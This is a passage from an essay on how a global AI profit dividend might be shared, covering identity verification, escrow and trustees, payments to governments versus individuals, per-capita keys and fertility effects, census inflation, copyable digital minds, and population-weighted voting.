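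Regulators in several countries have acted against Worldcoin, the iris-scanning project. Kenya suspended it in August 2023, and in May 2025 the Kenyan High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data collected there. Spain's data protection agency told it to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it had scanned minors and that people couldn't withdraw their consent. In January 2025, Brazil's agency barred it from paying people for their scans, because poor people might not feel free to refuse.

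The Brazilian objection would apply even more strongly to a global dividend. If the farmer had to have her eyes scanned to receive $48, more than a month's income, she would have little real choice. A fund could reduce the pressure by accepting several kinds of proof, such as an identity card, a biometric scan, or the word of trusted neighbours, though each extra option makes it easier to register twice.

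Proof of personhood also doesn't ensure that the right person gets the money. In 2023, journalists reported that traders were selling verified World ID accounts for $30 or less. The fund could ask people to repeat the scan before each payment, but that would cost more and exclude people who live far from a scanner.

A global register could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed the data to Myanmar, the country they had fled. Many of the refugees said they hadn't known this could happen. A payment fund only needs to confirm that a person is alive and hasn't already been paid, so it shouldn't ask for her religion or ethnicity.

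### Children's shares

Children are the hardest people to register. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had no registered birth. Babies' fingerprints and irises are difficult to scan reliably, so Aadhaar links children under five to a parent and takes their biometrics later. Until then, a fund would have to rely on a parent, a midwife or a village elder to confirm that a child existed, and some people would invent children, as some Ugandan officials invented teachers.

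A fund could avoid this by paying only adults, but that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that all persons count the same. It would also shift money from countries with young populations to countries with older ones. About half of Malawians are under 18, compared with less than a third of people worldwide. Malawi's 22 million people are 0.27% of the world's population, but its 11 million adults are only about 0.19% of the world's adults, so paying only adults would cut the country's share by about 30%.

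A better approach might be to date every registered child's share from birth and pay arrears to children registered late. The arrears would protect children in places with bad records, but paying out years of money at once would also attract fraud.

### Holding the money back

The founders could instead refuse to pay a government until it met certain conditions, and keep its people's money in escrow, an account that neither side can use until then. In *Blood Oil* (2016), the philosopher Leif Wenar makes a related argument about oil. He argues that a country's resources belong to its people, and notes that the two main human rights covenants say all peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. He concludes that a ruler may sell the oil only if the people could plausibly have authorised him, which requires that they can find out about the sales, discuss them, and object without risking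 prison or worse.

Wenar wants countries to stop buying oil from regimes that fail this test. He proposes that they put a tariff on goods from any country that keeps buying it, and hold the money in trust for the people whose oil that country bought until they have a minimally accountable government.

Applying Wenar's test to AI dividends would stop the venture from enriching a dictator, but it would also hurt his subjects. If the venture withheld an Eritrean's $48 a year for ten years and invested it at 4%, it would then owe her about $576, but she might have needed the first $48 to survive. A government that didn't care about its people would also have little reason to reform so that they could be paid.

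Governments can also accept conditions on how they spend money and later abandon them. When the World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad to the coast of Cameroon, Chad agreed to send much of its revenue through an account in London, spend most of it on priorities such as health and schools, and save 10% for future generations. Once the oil was flowing, Chad changed the law to abolish the savings fund and add security to the priorities. The Bank suspended its loans in January 2006 and the London account was frozen, but they soon compromised. In 2008 Chad, which no longer needed the Bank's money, repaid it early, ending the arrangement and the Bank's influence.

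Escrow can also last indefinitely. In 2022 the United States moved $3.5 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves into a Swiss foundation, so that the money could help Afghans without passing through the Taliban. Two years later, the foundation had earned interest but had made no payments to benefit Afghans.

Someone would also have to decide which governments could hold their people's shares. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies they would otherwise reject. If the United States controlled the venture, a government that was turned down might suspect the real reason was that it had bought Chinese chips. Published criteria and an independent panel would help, but only if the founders let the panel rule against their allies.

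Escrow makes more sense as a last resort for individual payments. The fund could pay people directly where possible and save the shares of those it couldn't reach safely. Their money would then depend on whether a payment could get through, rather than on whether their government had passed a test of good governance.

### An international trustee

Under another proposal, an international trustee would hold the shares for everyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, has described a fund that would belong to all of humanity and in which "everyone born on earth" would be entitled to a share. The Windfall Trust is based on this idea.

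An international trustee could keep shares away from corrupt governments, but it could also be corrupt or careless. Under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which ran from 1996 to 2003, Iraq sold oil despite sanctions, and the proceeds went into a UN-controlled account to pay for food and medicine. The programme helped to feed most Iraqis. But an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, concluded in 2005 that more than 2,000 companies had paid Saddam Hussein's government about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks. The UN controlled the account, but Iraq chose its customers and suppliers and collected the bribes from them. A fund that paid people directly would have fewer suppliers from which officials could collect bribes, though it would still have to hire payment companies.

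Holding money for individuals also requires good records. The US government has managed income from land for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans since the late nineteenth century. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued in an American court in 1996 because the government couldn't account for the money properly, and it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement in 2009. A Malawian farmer with a complaint about $48 couldn't realistically sue a trustee in Geneva. A global fund would therefore need local offices to investigate complaints for free and independent auditors to check a random sample of payments.

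### The case for paying governments anyway

Governments have several good arguments against being bypassed, the first of which is sovereignty. Dennis and colleagues note that people may legitimately worry about outsiders deciding how to allocate resources inside a country, particularly when the sums are large. They also note that payments through local governments raise worries about transparency and political interference. A foreign fund that held personal data on every Malawian and sent them a tenth of the country's GDP would have great influence over Malawi.

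People already receive money from abroad without their governments' help. The World Bank estimated that migrants sent about $685 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, and governments rarely regard these remittances as a violation of sovereignty. An equal payment to everyone also gives a foreign fund less influence than choosing projects would, because the fund doesn't decide how anyone spends the money. The sovereignty objection is stronger when it concerns the power to stop the payments, since a country whose people relied on them would have good reason to fear whoever held that power.

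A hostile government could also capture some of the money after it arrived. Uganda put a 1% tax on mobile-money transactions in 2018, then halved the rate and limited it to withdrawals after public protests. A government could also require banks to convert the dollars at an official exchange rate. If that rate were half the market rate, the farmer would receive $24 worth of local currency, and the government could keep the other $24 without visibly taxing anyone. It could also cut spending on schools and clinics by as much as the dividend brought in. Direct payment can't prevent any of this, but the farmer would at least know how much the fund had sent her.

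Another worry is that people who receive money from a global fund will expect less from their own government. There is some evidence for this from Uganda, where a World Bank evaluation cited by Hubbard suggested that abolishing compulsory school fees had given parents less reason to monitor schools' finances. People seem to watch money more carefully when they think of it as theirs. In an experiment in Indonesia, published in 2013, the political scientist Laura Paler found that people were more willing to monitor their local government when she had prompted them to think of its budget as coming from their taxes instead of from a windfall. This supports Moss's approach of paying people first and then taxing them. It gives less support to sending the whole sum to the government, because people can't monitor money they don't know about.

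The best argument for paying governments is that good ones can buy things that individuals can't. Malawi's 22 million people would be owed about $1.06 billion a year between them. Used together, that could vaccinate children, train nurses and repair roads, while a single farmer can't buy a stretch of road with $48. Whether she would be better off with public services depends on two things:

value of services per dollar = fraction that arrives × benefit of each dollar that arrives

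Suppose direct payments deliver 90 cents of each dollar. If only 13% of the government's money arrived, as in Uganda before 1996, each dollar that arrived would have to do about $7 worth of good to match the cash, which vaccines can probably do. If 80% arrived, each dollar would have to do only $1.13 worth of good, though plenty of government projects would fall short of that. A competent government, or even a mildly corrupt one with the right priorities, could therefore do more good than direct payments.

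The venture could make different choices for different countries. It could pay individuals by default and let a government apply to manage part of the money, such as a quarter, if independent researchers had tracked similar funds and found that at least 80% reached the intended recipients. A survey like Uganda's would cost very little compared with $1 billion a year. Some governments would refuse to be surveyed, but they would have to explain why to their citizens.

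### What people want

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public opinion about AI, also asked about these choices in the 2026 survey that found majority support for putting need first. It ran the survey with the Windfall Trust and recruited 1,041 participants from 64 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. According to the description of the project's *Global Dialogues* series, participants spend between 15 minutes and an hour giving their own views and considering other people's.

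| Topic | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What they want for their community if AI automates many jobs | Free public services, 57% | Direct cash, 10%, the least popular |
| How a global AI fund should deliver its resources | Cash sent straight to people, 67% | Government grants or better public services, 9% |
| Whether they trust their government to do what is right | Distrust it, 56% | Trust it, 27% |
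| What worries them about an AI wealth fund | Corruption in distribution, 48.7% | Government interference, 32.2% |
| How to use a limited budget | More to fewer people in need, 55% | |
| Which regions to serve first | The poorest, even if AI didn't cause their poverty, 64% | |
| Where to launch | Where need is greatest, even if that is slower, 65% | |
| Why to share AI's benefits | AI is built on shared human knowledge, 46% | Compensation for lost jobs, 32%; payment for personal data, 13% |

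The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. That would explain why 57% chose services for their community while only 9% wanted the fund to deliver services or government grants. But the two figures come from different questions, and there is a simpler explanation. Someone in a country with good hospitals might trust her own government to run them and still think that an international fund should only send money.

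Respondents favored needier places as well as needier people, which fits a fund that starts in Malawi better than one that sends $48 to someone in Zurich. Given a choice between a society that guarantees jobs and one that guarantees an income, 52% chose jobs and 39% chose income.

Most participants did not want governments to choose the trustee. For a new fund, 52% preferred a small team of experts, and for one that had reached global scale, 69% preferred a large representative council. Asked how to choose the council's members, 48% said mainly for their expertise, 34% said by election, and only 11% said by government appointment.

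Americans seem to prefer cash. In a national poll by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about business, 65% said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. In nearly every group, the most popular way to provide that benefit was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits.

The global survey's sample is a serious limitation. Two thirds of participants were under 35, and most were urban and comfortable online. The Collective Intelligence Project scores each round from 0 to 1 on how closely its participants match the world's population by country, sex and age. This round scored 0.296, based on 904 participants, so about 70% of the sample would have to be replaced for an exact match. A sample of about 1,000 can score at most 0.79.

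Researchers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, calculated that after such weighting the first seven rounds were on average as informative as a random sample of 189 people. If this round were similar, the true share who wanted cash could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 74%, compared with the 67% measured. Even 60% is far more than 9%, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

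Weighting the responses can't make up for people who were never asked. Hadfield found that rural people were severely underrepresented in the earlier rounds, and everyone in this round had reliable internet access and a way to receive money from a website. A global fund would find these people easiest to pay. The survey provides very little evidence about what a farmer without a phone would choose, or whether she would trust a stranger with a scanner more than her own government.

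## Does a per-person key reward countries for having more people?

Critics who say a per-capita key favours populous countries tend to make one of two complaints. Some object that India would collect about 158,000 times as much as Tuvalu. Others object that a country could raise its income from the fund by increasing its population.

If the venture pays $48 a year for each person, India receives about $71 billion and Tuvalu about $450,000. If the money belongs to people, India receives more because more people there are entitled to it, and an Indian and a Tuvaluan each get $48. The difference looks unfair only if the money belongs to states.

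If India broke up into its 28 states and 8 territories, a per-capita key would pay the same people the same total. A key that gave every country an equal share would pay them 36 shares instead of one. The square-root formula that the International Seabed Authority considered would also reward a break-up, because four equal quarters of India would together collect nearly twice as much as a single India. It is hard to see why a person's claim should depend on how many countries her region is divided into.

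The one good argument for giving small countries more than a per-person share is that a parliament or a tax office costs something to run however few people it serves. India makes a similar allowance when it divides national taxes among its states. Its formula counts each state's area and gives the smallest states a minimum on that criterion. This is a reason to help small governments such as Tuvalu's with their fixed costs, perhaps from a separate tranche, but not to count their citizens more than once.

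### What one more person is worth

The complaint about growth is more serious, and it needs some arithmetic. Suppose the fund divides a fixed sum T among N people, so that each receives D = T ÷ N, and a country of P people receives D × P. If one more child is born there, the country's total rises to T × (P + 1) ÷ (N + 1). The increase is:

gain to the country = D × (N − P) ÷ (N + 1) ≈ D × (1 − P/N)

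If each person receives $48, one more birth raises Malawi's total by $47.87 and India's by $39.46. India gains less because Indians hold almost 18% of all claims and so bear almost 18% of the dilution. Each existing person's payment falls by D ÷ (N + 1), or about six billionths of a dollar, which adds up to the child's $48 across 8.3 billion people. The birth moves money from everyone else to the child and adds none to the total, though she may later add some by buying AI services. Dennis and colleagues point out that growing populations are making poorer countries more important as markets.

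So the Malawians who were already there don't gain. Their country receives more in total but has one more person to share it with, and each of them gets very slightly less. The child's $48 benefits only those who control it, either her parents, if the fund pays them, or the government, if it holds the national block of shares. Migration, by contrast, leaves N unchanged, so the country a migrant moves to gains the full $48 and the country she leaves loses it.

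Whether this changes behaviour depends on how much an additional person costs. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 raising a child born in 2015 to the age of 17. Receiving $48 a year for eighteen years comes to $864, less than half of one percent of that. The sum matters much more in Malawi. If a farmer there lives on $438 a year in ordinary dollars and her child needs half as much, $48 covers about 22% of the child's upkeep, so the child would still cost her money, though less than before.

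A dividend of $1,000 a year would give the American couple $18,000 over 18 years, about 8% of their costs, while the Malawian mother would receive more than four times what her child costs her. But her own income would also more than triple, and she could count on the payment for life. People in poor countries often rely on their children for support in old age, and birth rates have usually fallen as countries grew richer, so a large dividend could push births in either direction. Paying it would take a venture worth about $207 trillion.

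A government makes a similar calculation. If it spends $100 a year on services for each resident and receives $48 for each, a new resident costs it $52 a year.

### Do payments lead to more births?

The best-known evidence comes from Alaska's oil dividend, which parents collect for their children. In *Economic incentives surrounding fertility*, Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2024) studied births after the dividend began in 1982. According to a summary by Singh et al., they found that fertility rose among women aged 20 and over but not among teenagers, with no evidence of a change in the time between births. Like the research on employment, the study can only compare Alaska with its own past or with other states, and Alaska was in the middle of an oil boom in the early 1980s, which may also have affected births.

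In *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility* (2022), Cowan and Douds used yearly changes in the dividend's size, which have little to do with any family's decisions, to test whether births rose after large payments. They estimated that two average payments in a row, compared with two of the smallest, would raise the birth rate from 80.03 to 86.53 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, an increase of 8%. The effect appeared one and two years after the payment and was largest for first births and among disadvantaged groups. The payments didn't affect the abortion rate.

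An 8% rise is large for a payment of one or two thousand dollars, but it may not mean that Alaskans end up with 8% more children. In an interview with Jilani, *Can a universal basic income solve America's baby bust?*, Douds said the payments at least brought parenthood forward, but she couldn't be sure Alaskans would have more children in total. The data also cover only about three decades of payments, and everyone in Alaska received the same amount in any given year, so other changes in those years could affect the estimate.

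There is another reason to be careful about applying the Alaskan result to a population key. *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women*, a study of Finland's basic income experiment, distinguishes the income effect of a payment, which makes a family better off, from its incentive effect, which rewards the family for doing something. The complaint about population keys is about the incentive effect. But a large dividend this year doesn't promise a large one to a child born two years from now. Cowan and Douds therefore probably measured mostly an income effect, in which couples who wanted a child could now afford one. That also fits their finding that first births rose most.

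Child benefits test the incentive directly, because parents receive them only if they have a child. In 2016 Poland began paying families about $125 a month for each child after the first, and in 2019 it added first children. Over 18 years that comes to about $27,000 per child. Gromadzki (2024), in *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty*, found that births jumped by about 6% nine months after the government announced the plan. Because Poland pays for all the children it would have had anyway, each additional birth was expensive. Gromadzki values 18 years of payments at $22,000 today, and for every 6 additional births the government pays for 106 children:

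$22,000 × 106 ÷ 6 ≈ $389,000 per additional birth

Gromadzki thinks 6% is probably too low, because some couples didn't trust the announcement and conceiving takes time. But every Polish family was eligible, so he couldn't isolate the effect over a longer period.

Spain's experience suggests that some of these births happen earlier than they otherwise would. González and Trommlerová, in *Cash Transfers and Fertility*, found that the birth rate rose by 3% when Spain introduced a child benefit, rose temporarily by another 4% when the government announced that the benefit would end, and fell by 6% when it ended. The announcement gave people a reason to have a baby before the deadline.

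Most of the money from a global dividend would go to poorer countries, where there is less evidence on how payments affect births, and what exists is less alarming. According to *COVID-19 emergency cash transfer and pregnancy in Brazil*, a randomised trial in Zambia that gave unconditional payments to families with a child found no significant effect on fertility, while a monthly payment per child in Argentina raised births among poor families that already had at least one. The studies reviewed in *The impact of child mortality on fertility in South Africa* found no evidence for the long-standing criticism that the country's child support grant encourages teenagers to get pregnant. *Relationship between Receipt of a Social Protection Grant for a Child*, another South African study, explains that a grant could even lower fertility, because money can make it easier for a woman to reach a clinic,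 find a better job, or depend less on her partner.

Poland's benefit was worth 34% of income per head among families with children, and $48 is 11% of the Malawian farmer's income. If births responded in the same proportion, Malawi would have about 2% more births. This crude estimate may be too high, given the results from Zambia and South Africa. But none of these schemes paid parents several times what a child costs, so they give little guidance about a dividend of $1,000.

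### Equal shares of the atmosphere

Climate negotiators argued about population long before anyone proposed a key for AI. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, ranked India among the five countries that contributed most to global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, attacked the ranking in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). Oceans and forests absorb part of what humans emit, and the institute had credited each country with a share of that absorption in proportion to its emissions, which gave the biggest polluters the biggest allowance. Agarwal and Narain allocated the absorption by population instead, which left India with almost no emissions above its share.

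The philosopher Peter Singer reached a similar conclusion in *One World* (2002). Nobody made the atmosphere and everyone needs it, so he took equal shares per person as the fairest starting point for future emissions. The law professor Sinden (2010) called this the "unremarkable conclusion" of anyone who thinks seriously about the question.

Singer also saw that such a rule would let a country gain permits at others' expense by increasing its population. Fixing each country's share by its current population would solve that, but would disadvantage countries with many young people about to have children. He suggested using the UN's forecast of each country's population in a future year, such as 2050. A country whose population grew less than forecast would have more permits per person, and one whose population grew faster would have fewer.

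The Global Commons Institute, a small London group founded by Aubrey Meyer, turned the idea into a timetable called contraction and convergence. The world would agree on a shrinking total of emissions, and countries' shares would move from their current levels to equal amounts per person by an agreed date. Negotiators could also choose a year after which population growth would no longer give a country more permits.

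The same timetable would suit an AI venture. Suppose the United States started with 52% of the equity, as in MacAskill's plan, and moved in equal steps over 30 years to its 4.2% share of the world's population. After 15 years it would hold about 28%. Investors would have time to earn their money back before ownership became equal per person, though they would pay less at the start for shares they knew would shrink.

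Posner and Sunstein (2009), in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, made the best-known case against equal emission rights. They argued that the rule should be compared with alternatives, including permits based on existing emissions and openly redistributive schemes. An equal allocation is an ineffective way to help the poor, because it isn't aimed at them. And if populous countries insisted on it, the countries that would have to buy permits might refuse to sign any agreement.

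The objection about aim also applies to an AI dividend, and it closely resembles the case for giving the poorest more. The objection about agreement is probably stronger for AI than it was for the climate. A rich country that rejects a climate treaty still suffers from the warming, whereas the United States already has most of the leading AI companies and could keep their profits by staying out of the venture. Climate negotiators never adopted equal emission rights, and under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country sets its own target.

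### India's frozen census

India has more experience than any other country with freezing a population count. The central government collects the taxes that grow fastest, such as income tax, while the states pay for much of the health care and education. About every five years, a Finance Commission recommends what share of central taxes should go to the states and how to divide it among them. The Sixteenth Commission, whose award runs from 2026 to 2031, kept the states' share at 41% of the shareable taxes.

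Population belongs in the formula because a state with more people needs more money to serve them. But in 1976 India adopted a policy of slowing population growth, and a state that succeeded would have lost money to states that didn't. The government therefore told the Eighth to Fourteenth Finance Commissions to use the 1971 census, according to The India Forum's *Continuity and Change in the 16th Finance Commission* (2026). The Fourteenth also gave a 10% weight to the 2011 figures, because states must also serve the people added since 1971.

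The Fifteenth Commission had to use the 2011 census, and some states complained to India's president about its instructions. It softened the change with a reward for low fertility. The Sixteenth could choose any census. It kept 2011, raised the weight for population from 15% to 17.5%, and cut the weight for "demographic performance" from 12.5% to 10%, according to *Performance over Privilege*, an article from India's institute of accountants (ICAI). According to PRS Legislative Research, which analyses Indian legislation, the Sixteenth also changed the measure of performance to a state's 2011 population divided by its population growth rate between 1971 and 2011, so a state that grew slowly scores well for its size.

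The states of Kerala and Bihar show how the two criteria work together. Kerala grew from 21.3 million people in 1971 to 33.4 million in 2011, or 56%. Bihar grew from 42.1 million to 104.1 million, or 147%. If they were the only two states in India, the money would divide like this:

| Criterion | Kerala | Bihar |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 1971 | 34% | 66% |
| Population in 2011 | 24% | 76% |
| Demographic performance | 46% | 54% |
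| 2011 population and performance, at the new weights | 32% | 68% |

India moved to newer population figures, then used the performance criterion to give Kerala back most of what it would have lost. People in Bihar still do well overall because the formula's largest criterion, weighted at 42.5%, favours low-income states.

Under the performance criterion, a state can lose money by having good hospitals or plenty of jobs, because its population also grows when fewer people die or when workers move in. The earlier measure, which used fertility, didn't have this problem.

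### What a frozen base year costs

India can correct its formula every five years, and it has a separate criterion for poverty. A treaty that permanently fixed a base year would have no such corrections and no poverty criterion, and its shares would drift far from equal per person.

Suppose two countries have 20 million people each in the base year and receive $960 million each, which is $48 a person. One grows by 2.5% a year and the other shrinks by 0.5%, which are roughly the rates of Malawi and Japan. If the payments stay the same, then after 30 years:

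growing country: 20 million × 1.025³⁰ = 42.0 million people, so $22.88 each

shrinking country: 20 million × 0.995³⁰ = 17.2 million people, so $55.79 each

A person in the growing country gets 41% of what a person in the shrinking one gets, and after 60 years only 17%. The people who lose are mostly children born after the base year, who live mainly in the poorest countries and had no say in their country's birth rate. Someone who supports equal shares because all people count the same can't easily accept this.

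Using Singer's forecasts would reverse the inequality at first. If the fund used correct population forecasts for 30 years ahead, each person in the growing country would start by receiving 2.4 times as much as each person in the shrinking one. Payments per person would become equal only in the forecast year.

A moving base year works better. If the fund always used population figures from ten years earlier, a person in the growing country would get 74% of what a person in the shrinking one got, and the gap wouldn't widen further. A new resident would bring their country no money for ten years, which is longer than most governments plan ahead.

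### Who gets counted?

Inflating a census costs almost nothing, so it is a much cheaper way to raise a country's share than having more children. If a statistics office counted a million people who didn't exist, its government would receive an extra $48 million a year and wouldn't have to build schools for them.

Nigeria shows how a census can go wrong when money depends on it. The federal government divides oil revenue among the states partly by population, and parliamentary seats also depend on population. The government threw out the results of the 1962 and 1973 censuses after bitter disputes between regions. The 1991 census found about 89 million people, tens of millions fewer than most estimates. The 2006 census gave Lagos State 9 million people, while the state's own count found 17.5 million. At $48 per person, the difference would be worth $408 million a year.

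A venture could use the UN's population estimates instead of national figures, but those also rely on censuses where they exist. Paying registered individuals would help more, because inflating a census would then bring in no money. To collect payments for eight million invented people, a dishonest official would have to register each one separately, with a different phone and face.

Governments also leave out people who do exist. Myanmar's 2014 census didn't count about 1.1 million people in Rakhine State, nearly all of them from the Rohingya Muslim minority, because the government refused to let them register as Rohingya. It then added an estimate of their number to the national total. If governments held the shares, Myanmar would have collected about $52 million a year for people it would not register and mostly did not recognise as citizens.

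A per-person key has to count migrants by either residence or citizenship. Nearly nine in ten people in the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. If the key counted residents, the government there would receive about $530 million a year, most of it for workers who can rarely become citizens. If the key counted citizens, the money for those workers would go to the governments of the countries they left, such as India, Pakistan and the Philippines. If each country applied its own rule, some people would count twice and stateless people might not count at all. One advantage of counting residents is that it pays countries for taking people in. Uganda, which hosts more than 1.7 million refugees, would receive over $80 million a year for them. All of these problems would be much smaller if the share belonged to the person and moved with her.

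People not yet born can't register anywhere, but a fund can protect their share by paying out less than it earns. If it earns a return of r a year after inflation and the population grows at n, it can keep everyone's payment constant by paying out:

payout rate = r − n

If the fund earned 4% a year and the population grew by 0.8%, it would pay out 3.2% and reinvest the rest. On $10 trillion, that is about $39 a person, compared with $48 if it paid out the whole return. The UN expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, after which the fund could pay out everything it earns. This rule treats people alike whenever they are born, without anyone having to guess how many there will be. Mongolia's coal-share scheme had no such provision.

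### Minds that can be copied

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that if some computer programs had minds that mattered morally, those minds could reproduce by copying themselves as fast as someone could supply the hardware. Human institutions are set up for new people who arrive slowly and take years to grow up. If one such mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber humans in 33 days.

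A head count is then open to abuse without any natural limit. Suppose the fund pays out $400 billion a year to everyone who counts as a person, and running one digital mind costs c dollars a year. Anyone who owns computers gains by making another copy as long as its dividend is larger than c. Copying stops only when:

$400 billion ÷ (humans + copies) = c

If a copy costs $10 a year to run, copying stops at 40 billion claimants. Each human gets $10, and humans together get 21% of the money. If a copy costs $1, there are 400 billion claimants, and humans together get 2%. As computing becomes cheaper, the human share falls towards zero, and most of the fund pays for electricity and chips. The same comparison between the dividend and the cost of one more claimant applies to a child in Malawi or a false name on a census form, but the high cost of raising children protects the fund from human parents.

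The founders could count only biological humans. That rule would be simple, and it may be right about today's AI systems, but it would rest on a view about consciousness that nobody can yet prove. If some digital minds turned out to have the same moral status as people, the argument from moral equality would apply to them too.

### Comparing the remedies

Besides changing the base year, founders could allocate shares by birth cohort, with an equal pot of money for each year's newborns. If each pot held $100 billion, the roughly 132 million babies born in a year would get about $760 each. An additional birth would dilute only the shares of children born in the same year, so older people would know exactly what share they had. But the child's country would still gain nearly the whole $760, so the rule would still reward population growth. If 8.6 billion copies of digital minds joined a cohort,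 each baby born that year would get only about $11.

Paying only adults delays the reward for having a child by 18 years and gives the money to the grown child, not to the parents who decided to have her. At 4% interest, a payment that starts 18 years from now is worth about half as much as one that starts today. But an adults-only rule would cut Malawi's share by about 30%. Holding each child's share in a trust until she turns 18 would remove the parents' incentive just as well without reducing the country's share.

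Founders could also cap any country's total share, for example at 10%. This would answer the complaint about large states, but each Indian would get about $27 and each Chinese person about $28, while everyone else would get about $59. That would be a strange result for a scheme based on moral equality. A limit on how much population growth counts each year would be easier to defend.

| Rule | When an additional birth pays | What a person in the growing country gets after 30 years, compared with the shrinking one | Effect of mass copying |
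|---|---|---|---|
| Current head count | At once | 100% | Dilutes everyone |
| Frozen base year | Never | 41% | None after the base year |
| Figures ten years old | After ten years | 74% | Dilutes everyone, ten years later |
| Equal pot per birth year | At once | 100%, within each birth year | Dilutes that year's babies |
| Adults only | After 18 years | 100%, among adults | Dilutes everyone, 18 years later |
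| Growth above 1% a year ignored | Only below the limit | 64% | Limited, if copies count within a country's total |

For humans, dividing the dividend by the current number of registered people seems best, at least while the dividend is small. The effect on births is probably slight, and every rule that removes the reward for growth either takes money from people in growing countries or makes children wait for theirs. Paying a child's share to the parents instead of a trust would give them some reason to have another child, but it would also feed the children they already have. If the dividend rose towards $1,000, it would make more sense to hold back part of each child's share until age 18.

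Digital minds need a different rule, and none of the rules in the table would work for them. One possibility is to make a digital mind divide its share with its copies, so that copying never adds to the total number of shares. If a mind with one share made 99 copies, each of the 100 minds would have a hundredth of a share. This prevents anyone from gaining shares by making copies, and it doesn't require deciding in advance that digital minds don't matter. A digital mind could fairly complain that human parents don't lose half their share when they have a child. The reply is that human populations take decades to double, so the other shareholders can be generous to new children.

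## Should equal shares bring equal votes?

A share can carry a claim on profits, a vote, or both, and moral equality supports equal votes more strongly than equal profits. The case for equal money is fairly weak, because $48 does far more for a farmer in Malawi than for a banker in Zurich. Votes, however, were Dworkin's own example of something everyone should have in equal amounts. Giving the banker two votes and the farmer one would give him more power over her, and it is hard to see what he could have done to earn it.

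An investor's contribution is also a better reason for extra money than for extra votes. A fair profit would repay someone who put $1 billion into the venture, but the investment gives him no obvious claim to decide what risks other people should run.

However, the right to a vote depends on the decision. The farmer has little claim to a say in where the venture buys its chips. She has a much stronger claim to a say in whether it releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it forbids her country to build its own AI. Moral equality therefore best supports equal votes on the biggest decisions, with more of the money going to the poor. Most plans for sharing AI instead offer money to many people but let only a few vote.

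### One share, one vote

If a venture allocated all its shares in proportion to population and each share carried one vote, India and China would together have 34.8% of the votes, based on current UN estimates. The nine founding members in MacAskill's plan would have 9.3%, compared with the 67% of the equity the plan gives them.

India and China couldn't pass anything by themselves, but if major decisions needed two thirds of the votes, as MacAskill proposes, they could block any of them by voting together. The nine founders couldn't block one without help. The seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) would together have a bare majority.

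A country's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to its influence. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), Gelman, Katz and Bafumi give the example of four districts with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three larger districts make a majority, so the district with 6 votes has as much power as the one with 12, and the smallest has none. MacAskill's plan would similarly leave every other voter with no power over ordinary decisions, because the American 52% would be a majority on its own.

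Voteless shares could give the United States even more control. If companies and individuals, who get no votes, bought the whole 23% on sale, and the project counted only shares that could vote, the United States would have 68% of the votes, or 78% if the shares reserved for countries in good standing didn't vote either. Both figures are above two thirds, so the only remaining check on major decisions would be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree.

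### When governments cast the votes

A government that casts all its people's votes the same way ignores everyone who disagreed. Suppose five countries with ten million people each vote on whether to release a model. In three countries 51% of people are in favour, and in the other two nobody is. The release is approved by three countries to two, although only 31% of the people support it. According to *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, no set of weights can make a council match the popular vote in every case.

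That example also assumes that governments do what most of their people want. China doesn't hold competitive national elections, so 17% of the votes would give more power to its leaders but not to its ordinary citizens. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because he thinks they are more likely to compromise and to insist on checks on each other's power. But the founding countries he proposes don't include India, the world's largest democracy.

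### Penrose's square-root rule

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose thought that population-weighted votes would be unfair even if every country were a perfect democracy. According to Machover (2007), in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he proposed a different rule for the UN General Assembly in 1946, when many people hoped that the UN would grow into a world government. Each country would get votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

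Penrose measured a person's influence by the chance that her vote decides the result. She decides a national vote only if everyone else splits evenly. If each person votes by tossing a coin, this happens half the time in a country of three people, because the other two disagree half the time. In a country of five it happens three times in eight. For a large number of voters, n, the chance is approximately:

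chance of deciding the national vote ≈ √(2 ÷ (π × n))

Counting everyone as a voter, for simplicity, this gives:

India: √(2 ÷ (π × 1,476,625,576)) ≈ 1 in 48,000

New Zealand: √(2 ÷ (π × 5,300,000)) ≈ 1 in 2,900

India has about 279 times as many people as New Zealand, but an Indian's chance is only about 17 times smaller, because 17 is roughly the square root of 279. To influence the venture, she must decide her country's vote and her country must decide the venture's vote:

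her influence = chance of deciding the national vote × her country's chance of deciding the venture's vote

If the venture has many members and none dominates, a country's chance of deciding the outcome is roughly proportional to its votes. Giving India 17 times as many votes as New Zealand would therefore make an Indian and a New Zealander equally influential, while giving it 279 times as many would make the Indian 17 times as influential.

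Weighting countries by the square root of their population makes more sense for votes than it does in the International Seabed Authority's formula for sharing money. A person's vote affects the outcome only when it is decisive, which is less likely in a larger country, whereas a dollar is worth the same to an Indian however many other Indians there are.

The next table shows how much the choice of rule matters if all 193 UN members take part. The square-root figures are approximate.

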